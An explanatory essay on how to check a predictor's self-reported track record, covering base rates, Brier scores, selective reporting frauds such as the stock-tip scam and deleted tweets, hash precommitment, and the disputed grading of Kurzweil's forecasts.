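# Checking a predictor's reported track record without taking its word

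## What a track record is and what there is to check

A track record is the full list of a predictor's past predictions and the outcome of each. The predictor can be a person, a firm, a computer model or an imagined being in a philosopher's example, as long as it makes its predictions before the events. People use track records to decide which predictors to believe, and very often they get the record from the predictor itself.

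Suppose a stranger says that he has correctly predicted 95 of the last 100 outcomes of some kind, football matches perhaps, and asks you to put money on his next prediction. To get from his sentence to a reason for betting, you need answers to five questions:

1. Did he make these predictions before anyone knew the outcomes, and are they all the predictions he made?
2. Who judged 95 of them to be right, and by what rule?
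3. Would a simple guess have done as well?
4. Could chance or deceit explain the report?
5. Does the record carry over to the next case?

A good answer to one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If the stranger filed all his predictions with a notary beforehand, you know that he made them and that none is missing. But if he predicted only that the sun would rise the next day, they are no evidence of skill.

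### Why not judge the prediction itself?

Someone who knows a field can judge a prediction on its merits, without checking the predictor's track record. Most of us don't know enough to do that for most of what we want forecast.

Goldman's *Experts* (2001) gives the standard statement of the problem. A novice hears two people who both claim expertise and contradict each other. He has no opinions in the field, or none he trusts, so he cannot judge the experts by whether they agree with him, as one scientist can judge another. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice can still use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past track records. The Parliament of Australia's *Expertise and public policy* gives policy makers much the same list as questions to ask.

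Most of these are weaker than they look. A novice cannot check the premises of the experts' arguments, so he can judge only how well they are presented, and coaching can improve a witness's presentation. Agreement from more experts helps only if they think for themselves. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence. Credentials show the approval of other experts, so they have the same limitation. Interests are easier to find out about, and they matter. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But often both sides have something to gain, so knowing their interests may not show which one to believe.

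Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence. Novices can check some of an expert's past answers, even though that might seem to require expertise too, because a statement they can't check at one time may become checkable later. For example, an ordinary person in 2000 could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day can look up and see. If someone gets claims like this right again and again, a novice who knows no astronomy can infer that the predictor has some special way of knowing. Mechanics and doctors pass the same sort of test when the car starts or the patient recovers.

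Goldman adds that a lucky guess can correctly answer a yes-or-no question, but is unlikely to identify which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure an ailment. He also concedes that novices often can't get at the record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to look up how the expert witnesses have done before. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic: it agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the issue himself, and doubts that assessing the people who testify is reliable either.

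Goldman's argument also requires a novice who can see the outcomes and knows what the expert predicted. The stranger's listener has only a number and has not seen any of the hundred predictions alongside the match results.

### Reported and audited records

The stranger offers a reported record, which you know only from the predictor or someone on its side. In an audited record, someone independent has checked the predictions, their dates, their completeness and the grading.

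Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, explains why the difference matters. You can reasonably argue that an instrument is reliable because its past readings were accurate, provided you have some independent reason to think they were. If your only reason is that you trust the instrument, the argument is worthless. Lipton calls this flaw "self-certification" and suggests that believing a man because he also says "Trust me!" may be another case of it. The stranger's 95 comes close to this, because the figure is only as credible as he is and so can't be a reason to believe him.

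*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) describes an audited record of predictions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. The tournament assessed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. The forecasters did not keep their own scores, so nobody has to take a participant's word for how well they did.

Such records are scarce outside tournaments and weather offices. *The 80% Forecasting Solution*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that a cancer doctor won't show you how long his earlier patients lived after treatment, and usually doesn't have the figures because he has lost track of them. Companies hire auditors, despite the bother, because investors insist on it, and the post calls it puzzling that customers don't insist on track records in the same way. A reader's comment offers a partial explanation,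 which is that many forecasters dislike having their forecasts recorded and judged, and that the good ones, who know how uncertain they are, may be more reluctant than the overconfident. If so, the people who come forward with a record are not a fair sample of those who could have one.

### Accuracy and base rates

*Resolution* means deciding, by a stated rule, which predictions were correct, and it has to happen before anyone can count the correct ones. People can disagree much more about whether "there will be unrest in the region" came true than about whether a predicted football score did. Meteorologists use "resolution" differently, to mean the ability of forecasts to sort events into groups with different outcomes.

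*Accuracy* is the share of predictions that came true. A guide to forecast verification from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives an invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days and no rain on the other 245. It rained on 82 of the 120 days and stayed dry on 222 of the 245, so 304 of the 365 forecasts were correct, an accuracy of 83%.

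The *base rate* is how often the event happens. In this invented year it rained on 105 days, or 29%, so a person who predicted "no rain" every morning would have been right on 260 days, or 71%. The forecaster's 83% has to be compared with that 71%. His *skill* is how much better he does than a simple reference forecast like this one, and statisticians have several scores for measuring it.

The reference forecast can be a good one. A meteorologist Lipton met on a hike told him that "persistence forecasting", which means predicting that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's, still compared favourably with more sophisticated techniques, though he allows that she may have been kidding. If the outcomes the stranger predicts go the same way 95 times in 100, anyone could have matched him by predicting the usual outcome every time.

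### Scoring a probability

Many forecasters state a probability instead of saying yes or no, which calls for a different kind of scoring. A forecaster who says "it will rain" is wrong if the day stays dry, but one who says "70%" may have judged the chances perfectly, since about three in ten such days should be dry. One outcome can hardly show whether 70% was a good estimate, so the checker needs a set of forecasts.

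One can check a set of forecasts for *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. Brier (1950) tabulated 85 rain forecasts this way in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was under 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or more. Higher probabilities did go with more rain, but the highest ones were too high. Good calibration doesn't prove knowledge, because a forecaster who states the base rate every day will also be well calibrated.

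Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, also proposed the score that now carries his name. In its usual modern form for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability stated for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Four forecasts show how it works:

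| Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | happened (1) | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | did not happen (0) | 0.36 |
| 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.50, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of 0.125. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

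A second forecaster leans the same way on all four events but states 1, 1, 1 and 0, claiming certainty each time. If we count anything above 50% as a "yes", both forecasters were right three times out of four, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But the second one's Brier score is 0.25, no better than saying 50% throughout, because the one miss adds a squared error of 1, averaged over four events.

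Squaring the error has a further purpose. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but states p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on what she states, so she does best by stating what she believes, which makes the first term zero. If she believes 70% and says 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she rounds up to 100% to sound impressive, it is 0.30. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". A score is called proper if forecasters can expect to do best by stating what they believe.

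Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version of the formula they use. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern score for a yes-or-no event. His ten example forecasts scored 0.19 on that scale, while forecasting the base rate of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. On the modern scale, those scores would be 0.095 and 0.21. In AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, giving even odds to every possibility scores 0.53. Even odds on a yes-or-no question can't score that on the modern scale, but the figure fits the older scale if some of the questions had more than two answers.

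A good score also doesn't show how hard the questions were. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay for the Metaculus Journal (Metaculus is a forecasting platform), King Odysseus hears that the oracle of Delphi reports a Brier score of 0.085. He suspects that the questions were easy, and the arithmetic supports his suspicion. Even an ideal forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, can expect a score that low only if most of the events are nearly certain to happen or not to happen, with probabilities typically above about 90.6% or below about 9.4%.

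### Luck, lying and the next case

If each match was an even bet, the stranger's chance of getting at least 95 out of 100 right by tossing a coin is less than one in 10²². Luck is therefore not a serious explanation for one man with one complete list, but lying is, because he can easily say "95" whatever his real score was.

Even a true record may not hold for new cases. Lipton observes that every minute of his life so far has been followed by another, which is no reason to think him immortal. People's motives add another problem. Lipton argues that checking an informant's honesty in some cases is a guide to the unchecked cases to the extent that someone who would lie in those would also have lied in the checked ones. A confidence trickster deliberately breaks that link by being honest about small bets until a large one comes along.

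In ordinary forecasting, a good audited record on many questions tends to predict a good record on similar ones. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports on tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which the winning team picked out its top performers each year and grouped them into elite teams. These forecasters kept up high accuracy two years in a row, across hundreds of questions, although many would be expected to slip back towards the average if their earlier success was partly luck. AI Impacts reports that roughly 70% of these "superforecasters" kept their status from one year to the next, so a sizeable minority of the people at the top in any one year won't be there the next.

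Short records are much less safe to rely on. In Huang's computer model in *Track Records*, simulated scientists estimate a coin's bias by tossing it once each round and taking advice from whoever has predicted the tosses best so far. They can all see each other's complete and correctly graded records, which is more than any real novice can hope for. The group still ended up less accurate than one whose members ignored each other. In the early rounds some members had good records by luck, the others adopted their opinions, and soon everyone's views were so alike that no one could tell from the records which members were better. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited 50 tosses before listening to anyone. Someone judging a single stranger is in a different position from these scientists, who influence one another, but has the same reason to distrust a short winning streak. The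 model leaves out differences in difficulty, but Huang notes that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a lesser one.

If the predictor agrees, the checker can sometimes give them a test instead of examining their past predictions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a newsletter article, describes a test developed by a Forecasting Research Institute team led by Mark Himmelstein, and reports that it predicts more than 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings.

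## Whether the list of predictions is complete and was fixed in advance

A record can be worthless even if every prediction in it is genuine, correctly dated and correctly graded. This happens when someone chooses which predictions to show after seeing how they turned out, as swindlers do on purpose in one well-known scam.

### The stock-tip fraud

An adviser writes to 10,240 people, telling half of them that a share will rise over the coming week and the other half that it will fall. A week later, he stops writing to those who got the wrong tip and splits the rest in the same way. He repeats this every week. After ten weeks, ten people have received ten correct tips in a row, and he asks them to pay for the eleventh.

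Each of the ten people who received ten correct share tips has much better evidence than someone who merely hears a stranger claim 95 correct predictions out of 100. He got every tip before the event, still has the letters, and checked the share price himself. If the adviser had been guessing, any given person would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of receiving ten correct tips, so he reasonably rules out luck. But he can't see that the adviser sent 20,460 tips in all, exactly half of them wrong. Each time, the adviser told half the recipients that the share would rise and the other half that it would fall, then wrote again only to those who had received the correct tip. Ten people were bound to end up with a perfect run whatever the share did, so the eleventh tip is no better than a guess.

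*Letters from a clairvoyant*, by the science journalist van Maanen, traces the history of the scheme. The mathematician John Allen Paulos made it famous in *Innumeracy*, where the adviser starts with 32,000 letters, has 500 people left after six rounds, and asks each for $500. But the Canadian magazine Maclean's had printed a short story with the same plot in 1954, and Alfred Hitchcock's television series used it in 1957. In the television version, an accountant takes $15,000 from the company safe and stakes it on the final tip, which comes true. The "prophet", by then in jail, had sent an arbitrary last tip to each of his 125 remaining victims, so it was no surprise that some of them profited. In the magazine story, a post office official can't find out how much money people lost because most victims won't admit they fell for it.

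In *Betting On Math*, a book extract, Ellenberg says he has often heard the story told as true but found no evidence that it happened. The closest thing he found was a 2008 television show in which the magician Derren Brown mailed horse-racing picks to thousands of Britons until one person was convinced that he had a foolproof system. Ellenberg points out that the con works by leading the victim to draw a false conclusion from something true.

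### Selection without a swindler

A perfect record can arise by chance, without anyone planning it. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian quotes Paulos on a thousand investors, half of whom beat the share index by chance in any given year. Half of those beat it again the next year, and so on, until about one investor has beaten it every year and appears on the cover of Fortune.

The arithmetic depends on whom you ask about. For an investor you picked out beforehand, the chance of ten lucky years in a row is about 0.1%. The chance that at least one of the thousand has such a run is

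1 − (1 − 1/1024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.62

or 62%. An auditor who went through the winner's books would find nothing wrong, because his own record is complete. What is missing is the records of the other 999. So it isn't enough to check the list in front of you. You also need to know how many other people were trying, and how this one came to your attention.

Each further correct prediction doubles the number of coin-tossing forecasters needed to produce one perfect run by luck, and a record like the stranger's 95 out of 100 would take more forecasters than there are people on Earth. Deleting misses takes far fewer guesses. Someone who tosses a coin for 190 matches will get about 95 right, and can then delete 90 misses to leave a record of 95 right and 5 wrong. A perfect run of ten takes about a thousand coin-tossers, or one person who makes about twenty predictions and deletes the misses. If a record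 is both long and impressive, missing entries are therefore a much more plausible explanation than one lucky forecaster among many.

Fund companies sometimes choose which whole track records to show the public through a practice called incubation, which isn't clearly fraud. A company starts several mutual funds with no outside investors, waits to see how they do, then closes the poor ones and opens the good ones to the public with their past returns. *Star Creation*, an academic article on incubation, calls it misleading because the companies don't tell investors about the funds they closed. Richard Evans, who did the first major study of the practice, describes the logic in the Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*: "You take 10 funds, one is going to hit." One firm incubated about a dozen funds, one of which had a historical return of 30%. Investors put more than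 $2 billion into that fund, but its performance after it opened to the public was mediocre.

*Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) reports that incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5% after adjusting for risk, but that the advantage disappeared once they opened to the public. According to the Darden School of Business, almost 25% of new funds were incubated during the study period, 1996 to 2005. One would expect the advantage to disappear if the companies had been picking out lucky funds, although *Star Creation* mentions another cause, that some companies subsidise their funds during incubation and stop afterwards. An outsider can correct for either cause, most safely by judging a fund only on its returns after it opened to the public. Evans found that the bias can also be removed by filtering funds by age, or by the date they got their ticker, the code under which investors look them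 up. Leaving out small funds doesn't remove it.

### Funds that choose when to report

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people. Thousands of them send their monthly returns to commercial databases, which investors use to compare funds. Investors treat a manager's past returns as a reason to trust his next decisions, much as they would treat a forecaster's correct predictions, though a return isn't itself a prediction.

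Reporting to these databases is voluntary, so managers can decide whether and when to start, and when to stop, as Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield (2012) note in *Change You Can Believe In?*. A manager can wait until he has had some good years and then enter the database with those years already filled in, which researchers call backfilling. A manager whose early years were bad may never enter. Survivorship bias arises when funds close and drop out of the comparison, so that the remaining funds make the industry look better than it was. Even when closed funds stay in the data, their worst returns may be missing. According to Swedroe, in *Revisionary Hedge Fund History*, failed funds often don't report their last returns, and one study estimated that this inflates reported returns by 3% to as much as 6%.

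Patton and his co-authors examined whether funds change returns that they have already reported. Each database update includes every fund's whole history as well as the newest month. Someone who looks only at the latest update can't tell whether a return from 2003 is the one the fund gave at the time. The researchers compared what each fund reported for the same month in successive copies of the data, using 40 copies saved between July 2007 and May 2011.

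The published version of the study covers 12,128 funds. Patton (2016), in *Change You Can Believe In?*, a summary with the same title, gives these figures for the share of funds that changed at least one past monthly return:

| Size of the change | Share of funds |
|---|---|
| at least 0.01% | 44.9% |
| at least 0.1% | 38.9% |
| at least 0.5% | 27.7% |
| at least 1% | 21.3% |

The average monthly return in the sample was 0.62%, so about a fifth of the funds changed at least one month's reported return by more than that average.

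Managers can have innocent reasons to revise a return. Institutional Investor's *Much Ado About Hedge Fund Revisions* argues that investors expect preliminary estimates to change and usually see only small changes. That is a fair answer to the 44.9% figure, since a change of 0.01% could hardly mislead anyone. It is a weaker answer to larger revisions and to revisions of old returns. A manager who estimated the value of something hard to sell would normally correct the estimate within a few months, but only about a quarter of the revisions were to returns up to three months old, and almost half were to returns more than a year old. Reversed signs, swapped digits and similar errors could explain less than 2% of the revisions.

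On average, funds revised their past returns downward, so an investor who decided early saw higher returns than the ones the funds settled on. The 2012 paper describes a real fund, which it calls Hedge Fund X, that reported a double-digit gain for the last quarter of 2008, when few funds did so well. A few months later, the fund changed the gain to a large loss. It later lowered its reported return for another good month, and in 2009 it closed.

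The study shows that revisions are a bad sign, though it can't show what any manager intended. At the date of each saved copy, the researchers separated the funds that had ever changed their history from those that had not, and followed both groups forward. The funds that had never revised did better by about 0.3% a month, or 3.6% a year. Perhaps no deceit is involved and badly run funds simply keep poor books and lose money, but an investor would want to avoid them in either case.

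Records of actual recommendations have the same problem. Patton and colleagues cite work by Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston, who compared yearly copies of a database of stock analysts' recommendations from 2001 to 2007. Up to 20% of the entries they could match differed from one copy to the next. Changes were more common for bold recommendations and for those of star analysts. When the researchers restored the original entries, analysts who had done well were less likely to keep doing well than the altered data had suggested.

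### The account that foretold the World Cup final

On 13 July 2014 Germany beat Argentina 1–0 in the football World Cup final, with a goal by Mario Götze in the second half of extra time. The Twitter account @FifNdhs showed five tweets from before the match. One promised to prove that FIFA, the sport's governing body, was corrupt. The other four predicted the score, a German win in extra time, a goal by Götze, and a goal in the second half of extra time. International Business Times' *'FIFA Corruption' Twitter Account, Predictions Are Fake, Screenshots Reveal* (2014) reported that the account gained more than 45,000 followers and that many people took the tweets as proof of match-fixing.

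One Twitter account said FIFA had fixed the World Cup. The dates on its tweets were real, but its owner had posted a great many possible events and then deleted the ones that did not happen. Other people's screenshots still showed some of the wrong predictions. Sports Illustrated's *The Twitter account saying FIFA fixed the World Cup is a fraud* (2014) describes a method from another sports site, which is to post every outcome on a locked account that outsiders can't read, delete the wrong guesses, and then unlock the account.

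Lumley (2014), a statistician, points out in *Multiple testing, evidence, and football* that Twitter can prove that you made a prediction, but not that you didn't also make a different one. Lumley would accept a tweeted prediction as good evidence if many people had retweeted it before the match, when nobody knew which tweets the account's owner would delete. Lumley would also accept a single tweet that predicted something extremely unlikely, such as Germany's 7–1 win over Brazil in the semi-final.

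It matters whether one tweet predicts the whole unlikely event or separate tweets each predict a part of it. Suppose someone wants to cover ten possible scores, thirty possible scorers and four periods in which the winning goal might come. With a separate tweet for each detail, he needs 10 + 30 + 4 = 44 tweets, and after the match he deletes all but the three that came true. If each tweet has to name the score, the scorer and the period together, he needs up to 10 × 30 × 4 = 1,200. Readers of @FifNdhs saw four correct details and multiplied together the odds against each, but the account's owner only had to guess each detail separately.

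### When there was never a list

Some people claim a track record without having written down any definite predictions. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a forum post, describes a financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing and that nobody can tell when it will come. Each time the market falls, he reminds everyone that he warned them, but he never counts the months when nothing happened. According to the post, forecasts should be recorded in advance, stated clearly enough to be judged, and given as numbers, and there should be enough of them to rule out a fluke or cherry-picking.

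The post mainly criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who has said he came off better than the economist Robin Hanson in an old debate about how AI would develop. The post treats this as an opinion formed afterwards. A reader commenting below it agrees with the standard but thinks the post dwells too much on one man, since few people in the same circle have a proper record. The post credits Yudkowsky for making bets. A bet fixes a claim and its date, and leaves a copy with an opponent who has a financial reason to remember it. However, a bettor could also bet the opposite way with someone else and mention only the bet he won.

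### Committing to a prediction without revealing it

Forecasters sometimes have good reasons not to publish a prediction in advance. The textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* illustrates this with Alice, who wants to sell Bob her method of picking stocks. She offers to show him last month's picks. Bob answers that she could have changed them once she knew the results, and asks for this month's. But if she shows him those, he can buy the stocks without paying her.

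Cryptographers solve this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text or file into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string. With a good hash function it is also practically impossible to work back from the string to an unknown text, or to find two texts that give the same string. Alice can then do the following:

1. She writes her prediction in definite words and adds a long piece of random text.
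2. She computes the hash of the whole.
3. She publishes the hash somewhere that dates it and where she can't alter it, such as a newspaper.
4. After the outcome, she discloses the prediction and the random text. Anyone can compute the hash again and compare it with the published one.

She needs the random text because there are often few possible predictions. If she had hashed only "rise" or "fall", Bob could hash both words and see which one matched. Algorand's *Flipping a Coin Using Hashing* gives the same reason for adding a secret random value when two people bet on a coin toss.

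If the hashes match, Bob knows that these exact words existed by the day of publication. This precommitment stops Alice from changing a prediction or its date, but only if the hash function is sound. As a joke, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections* that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the next president, and published a hash of their prediction a year before the vote. They had prepared twelve documents with the same hash, one for each of twelve possible winners, including Barack Obama and John McCain. After the election, they could have published the correct document and thrown away the rest.

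Stevens and colleagues used MD5, a hash function for which other researchers had found a way to construct pairs of files with the same hash. They hid an image in each of twelve documents and put specially calculated data inside it, so that first pairs of documents and then groups of them had the same hash. Matching all twelve took eleven such steps, each less than two days' work for a PlayStation and an ordinary PC. Nobody who examined only one of the documents could have told that eleven others had the same hash. Stevens and colleagues advised people to stop using MD5. As far as anyone knows, this trick does not work with a modern function such as SHA-256.

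But a cheat can get around this without breaking the hash function. He can write twelve different predictions, publish the hash of each under a different name, and disclose only one prediction, which will pass every check Bob can make. Hashing makes this kind of cheating harder to catch. The people who took screenshots of @FifNdhs could read the contradictory tweets, but a screenshot of twelve hashes would show only meaningless strings. The stock-tip adviser could hash his tips in the same way, and his last ten victims would have cryptographic proof that he made ten correct predictions in a row.

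### How to make sure that nothing is missing

In each of these cases, outsiders found the missing or altered entries because somebody else had kept a copy. The researchers had old versions of the hedge fund databases, and football fans had screenshots. These copies survived by luck or because someone happened to be curious. A checker who wants a more reliable record has to arrange for copies to be kept before the predictions begin.

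One arrangement is a public register, where anyone can post a dated prediction and nobody can edit or remove it afterwards. Readers could then see all 95 misses by the man who predicted 190 matches. A register would also prevent the stock-tip fraud, because everyone would see the same tip. Someone who has received a run of correct tips by private letter can therefore ask the adviser to post his next ten in public. Predictors who want secrecy can register hashes of their predictions, provided that any prediction they don't reveal by an agreed date counts as wrong. A register can't by itself stop one person from using twelve accounts. Whoever runs it has to tie each account to a real identity, and even then can't know about predictions made elsewhere.

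A fixed list of questions makes omissions visible without any search for them. Someone who must forecast rain or no rain for every day of a year owes 365 forecasts, and if only 340 turn up, everyone can see that 25 are missing. The checker can count those as wrong, or fill them in with a simple guess such as the base rate, so that the forecaster gains nothing by skipping the days he finds hard. Someone other than the forecaster should write the list, and should do so before anyone knows the outcomes. (Scoring an AI system on events that are already over is a different kind of test, with problems of its own.)

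Even when the list of questions is fixed in advance, someone can cheat by entering under many names. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so a person who submits all of them is certain to get a perfect score. The organiser therefore has to limit each person to one entry. The organiser also has to publish how many people took part, since the best of a thousand honest guessers will look skilled too. Giving the winners a new list tests whether they were just lucky. The superforecasters passed this kind of test in their second year, while the incubated funds failed it.

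Predictors can also send each prediction to a third party, such as a notary or an auditor, who records it on arrival and releases all of them at the end. This suits people who can't publish their predictions, or even hashes of them. But the third party can vouch only for what it received, and someone with twelve predictions could leave each with a different notary, then name only the notaries holding correct ones. So the checker should choose the third party, or the predictor should name one publicly before starting and accept that predictions kept anywhere else don't count.

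Since 2012, the 200 or so largest American hedge funds have had to send detailed quarterly reports to the regulator, and smaller ones report once a year in less detail. Only the regulator sees these reports, so investors can't use them. Patton argues that mandatory, audited disclosure would help regulators and would be worth considering for investors too. The drawbacks he lists are the paperwork and the risk that competitors could work out a fund's trading strategy from its holdings.

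## Who decides which predictions came true

Even a complete, dated list of predictions can't be scored until someone decides which ones came true. Two honest people can look at the same facts and disagree about a claim like "computers are common in clothing", so a predictor's score can depend a great deal on who grades it.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil is an unusually well-documented case. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. After 2009 ended, both he and other people graded his predictions for that year.

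### Kurzweil's grades

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counts 147 predictions for 2009 and calls 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. Most of the "essentially correct" predictions were late, but he expected them to come true within a year or two. He combines the first two groups, 127 predictions in all, to claim a success rate of 86%.

He prints each prediction with his verdict and his reasons, so readers can disagree with him point by point. He also objects, with reason, that one critic listed three accurate predictions and five false ones and ignored nearly all the rest, since picking out the misses distorts a record as much as picking out the hits.

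### Other people's grades

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studied predictions about AI, avoided this problem by choosing predictions at random. He first graded ten of Kurzweil's predictions himself and found five more or less true, four more or less false and one impossible to classify. He didn't want to rely on a single judge, so he asked for volunteers. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the results, and a companion post of the same title explains the method.

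Armstrong split the predictions into 172 separate statements. Eighteen people offered to grade them, and nine did. Each received the statements in a different random order and worked down the list, so nobody could pick out the embarrassing ones. One volunteer graded all 172, while another graded only 10. The nine volunteers gave 531 grades in total, about three per statement, on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), with 3 for "cannot decide". A second group graded the same statements on Youtopia, a site where volunteers collected points, but could choose which ones to grade.

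| Grader | Material | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 predictions | 50% | 40% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 statements | 30% | 57% |

Kurzweil's 86% doesn't count his 17 partly correct predictions as correct, while the volunteers' 42% includes the statements they called weakly true. Counting the partly correct ones would raise his score to 144 out of 147, or 98%. The categories don't match exactly, because some volunteers might have called a partly correct prediction weakly false, but the real disagreement is probably larger than the gap between 86% and 42%. Another outsider, the Forbes writer Alex Knapp, also judged most of the predictions wrong, according to The New Atlantis.

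### Late predictions

Kurzweil uses a bet to defend predictions of his that come true late. In 2002, he and Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 over whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. To pass, a machine has to be mistaken for a human in conversation. Kurzweil accepts that if a computer failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the bet. But he says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct", because his critics think he is wrong by centuries or that it will never happen.

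This is a good argument against someone who said "never", but a poor one for anybody who relied on the date. Kurzweil himself explains why dates matter. He writes that he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing, and he wanted his projects to suit the world that would exist when he finished them.

When a technology is improving quickly, describing a failed prediction as late can also make a large error sound small. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second by 2009. He says he was off by a few years, since IBM planned to start up such a machine in 2012. That machine was to be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest in the world at the time of his assessment. If computing speed doubles every year, a prediction that is three years late is also wrong by a factor of eight.

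But lateness explains little of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers. Without the 12 late predictions, he would still have given himself 78%. The volunteers also allowed for lateness, because Armstrong told them to count a statement as true if it had come true by 2011.

### What the words meant

Much more of the gap seems to come from how people read the predictions. Kurzweil predicted that most people would mainly use portable computers, and marks this correct because laptops had begun to outsell desktops. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards. Laptops have keyboards, but he marks this correct too, because he counts music players, cameras and phones as portable computers. He points out that the original passage was about devices that make phone calls and give directions, so the wider reading isn't absurd. Still, he used a different meaning of "portable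 computer" for each prediction, and each time that meaning made the prediction true.

Several other verdicts depend on words such as "common" and "typical":

- He predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence includes iPods clipped to sleeves and a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets.
- He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies. To get near a dozen he counts the chips in a printer and a headset, and he expects to pass it soon by counting each core of a processor as a computer.
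- He predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use. He says they already were in image sensors, but also cites a forecast that one main type would make up 6% of the chip market by 2015.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010, and remarks that he would still consider himself technically correct.

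Armstrong's volunteers, by contrast, were told not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood by a statement, and whether that reader could have profited from believing it. Armstrong illustrated the danger of hindsight with an invented prophecy, "Two mighty towers will fall". After September 2001 it seems to refer only to the World Trade Center attacks, but beforehand it could have meant the decline of two institutions, or a film of Tolkien's *The Two Towers*.

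Kurzweil asked whether a prediction was true on some reasonable reading, while the volunteers asked whether it would have told people anything in advance. The volunteers' question is better for someone deciding whether to rely on a predictor, because that person must act on the next prediction before knowing which reading will fit.

An author judging his own predictions can also draw on his memory of what he meant. Kurzweil often supports a verdict by recalling what computers were like when he wrote the prediction. His memory may be accurate, but nobody else can check it, and it is easy to remember having meant what happened.

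### Partial credit

The score also depends on what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer, commenting on Armstrong's results, says he marked the first statement false and the second true. Counting the statements separately gives a failed prediction about roads one point out of two. Splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is false, a grader may count four errors where the author would count one.

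The volunteers could also be wrong about the facts. Another commenter suggests that they may not have known how widespread the newest gadgets were, and that Kurzweil may have overestimated this. The commenter proposes showing the volunteers Kurzweil's reasons and seeing how many change their grades. That would be a good test, since presumably only the volunteers who had missed a fact, rather than read the words differently, would change their grades.

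### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 and 34 graders. They rated 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false, and couldn't decide about 10%, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The share rated at least weakly true was 24%, down from 42% for the 2009 predictions.

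Predicting twenty years ahead is harder than predicting ten, but some of the drop may come from a change in the rules. The first group of volunteers allowed two extra years, while the second had to judge whether a statement was true in 2019. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil’s 1999 predictions for 2019* also told the second group to ignore the effects of COVID-19. This mattered for Kurzweil's predictions about remote learning, which looked much better in the spring of 2020 than they had a few months earlier. Armstrong says he hesitated over the rule. Either choice was defensible, but he had to choose when he already knew which predictions the rule would hurt.

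Under the same instructions, a precise prediction can get a lower grade than a vaguer one. A prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" would count as false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would count as true or weakly true.

The graders agreed only moderately. The standard deviation of the grades, a measure of their spread, averaged 0.97 per statement. It would be 0 if everyone gave the same grade, and 2 if half said "true" and half said "false". The graders were unanimous on five statements, all of which they called false. One was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn over the eyes.

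### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

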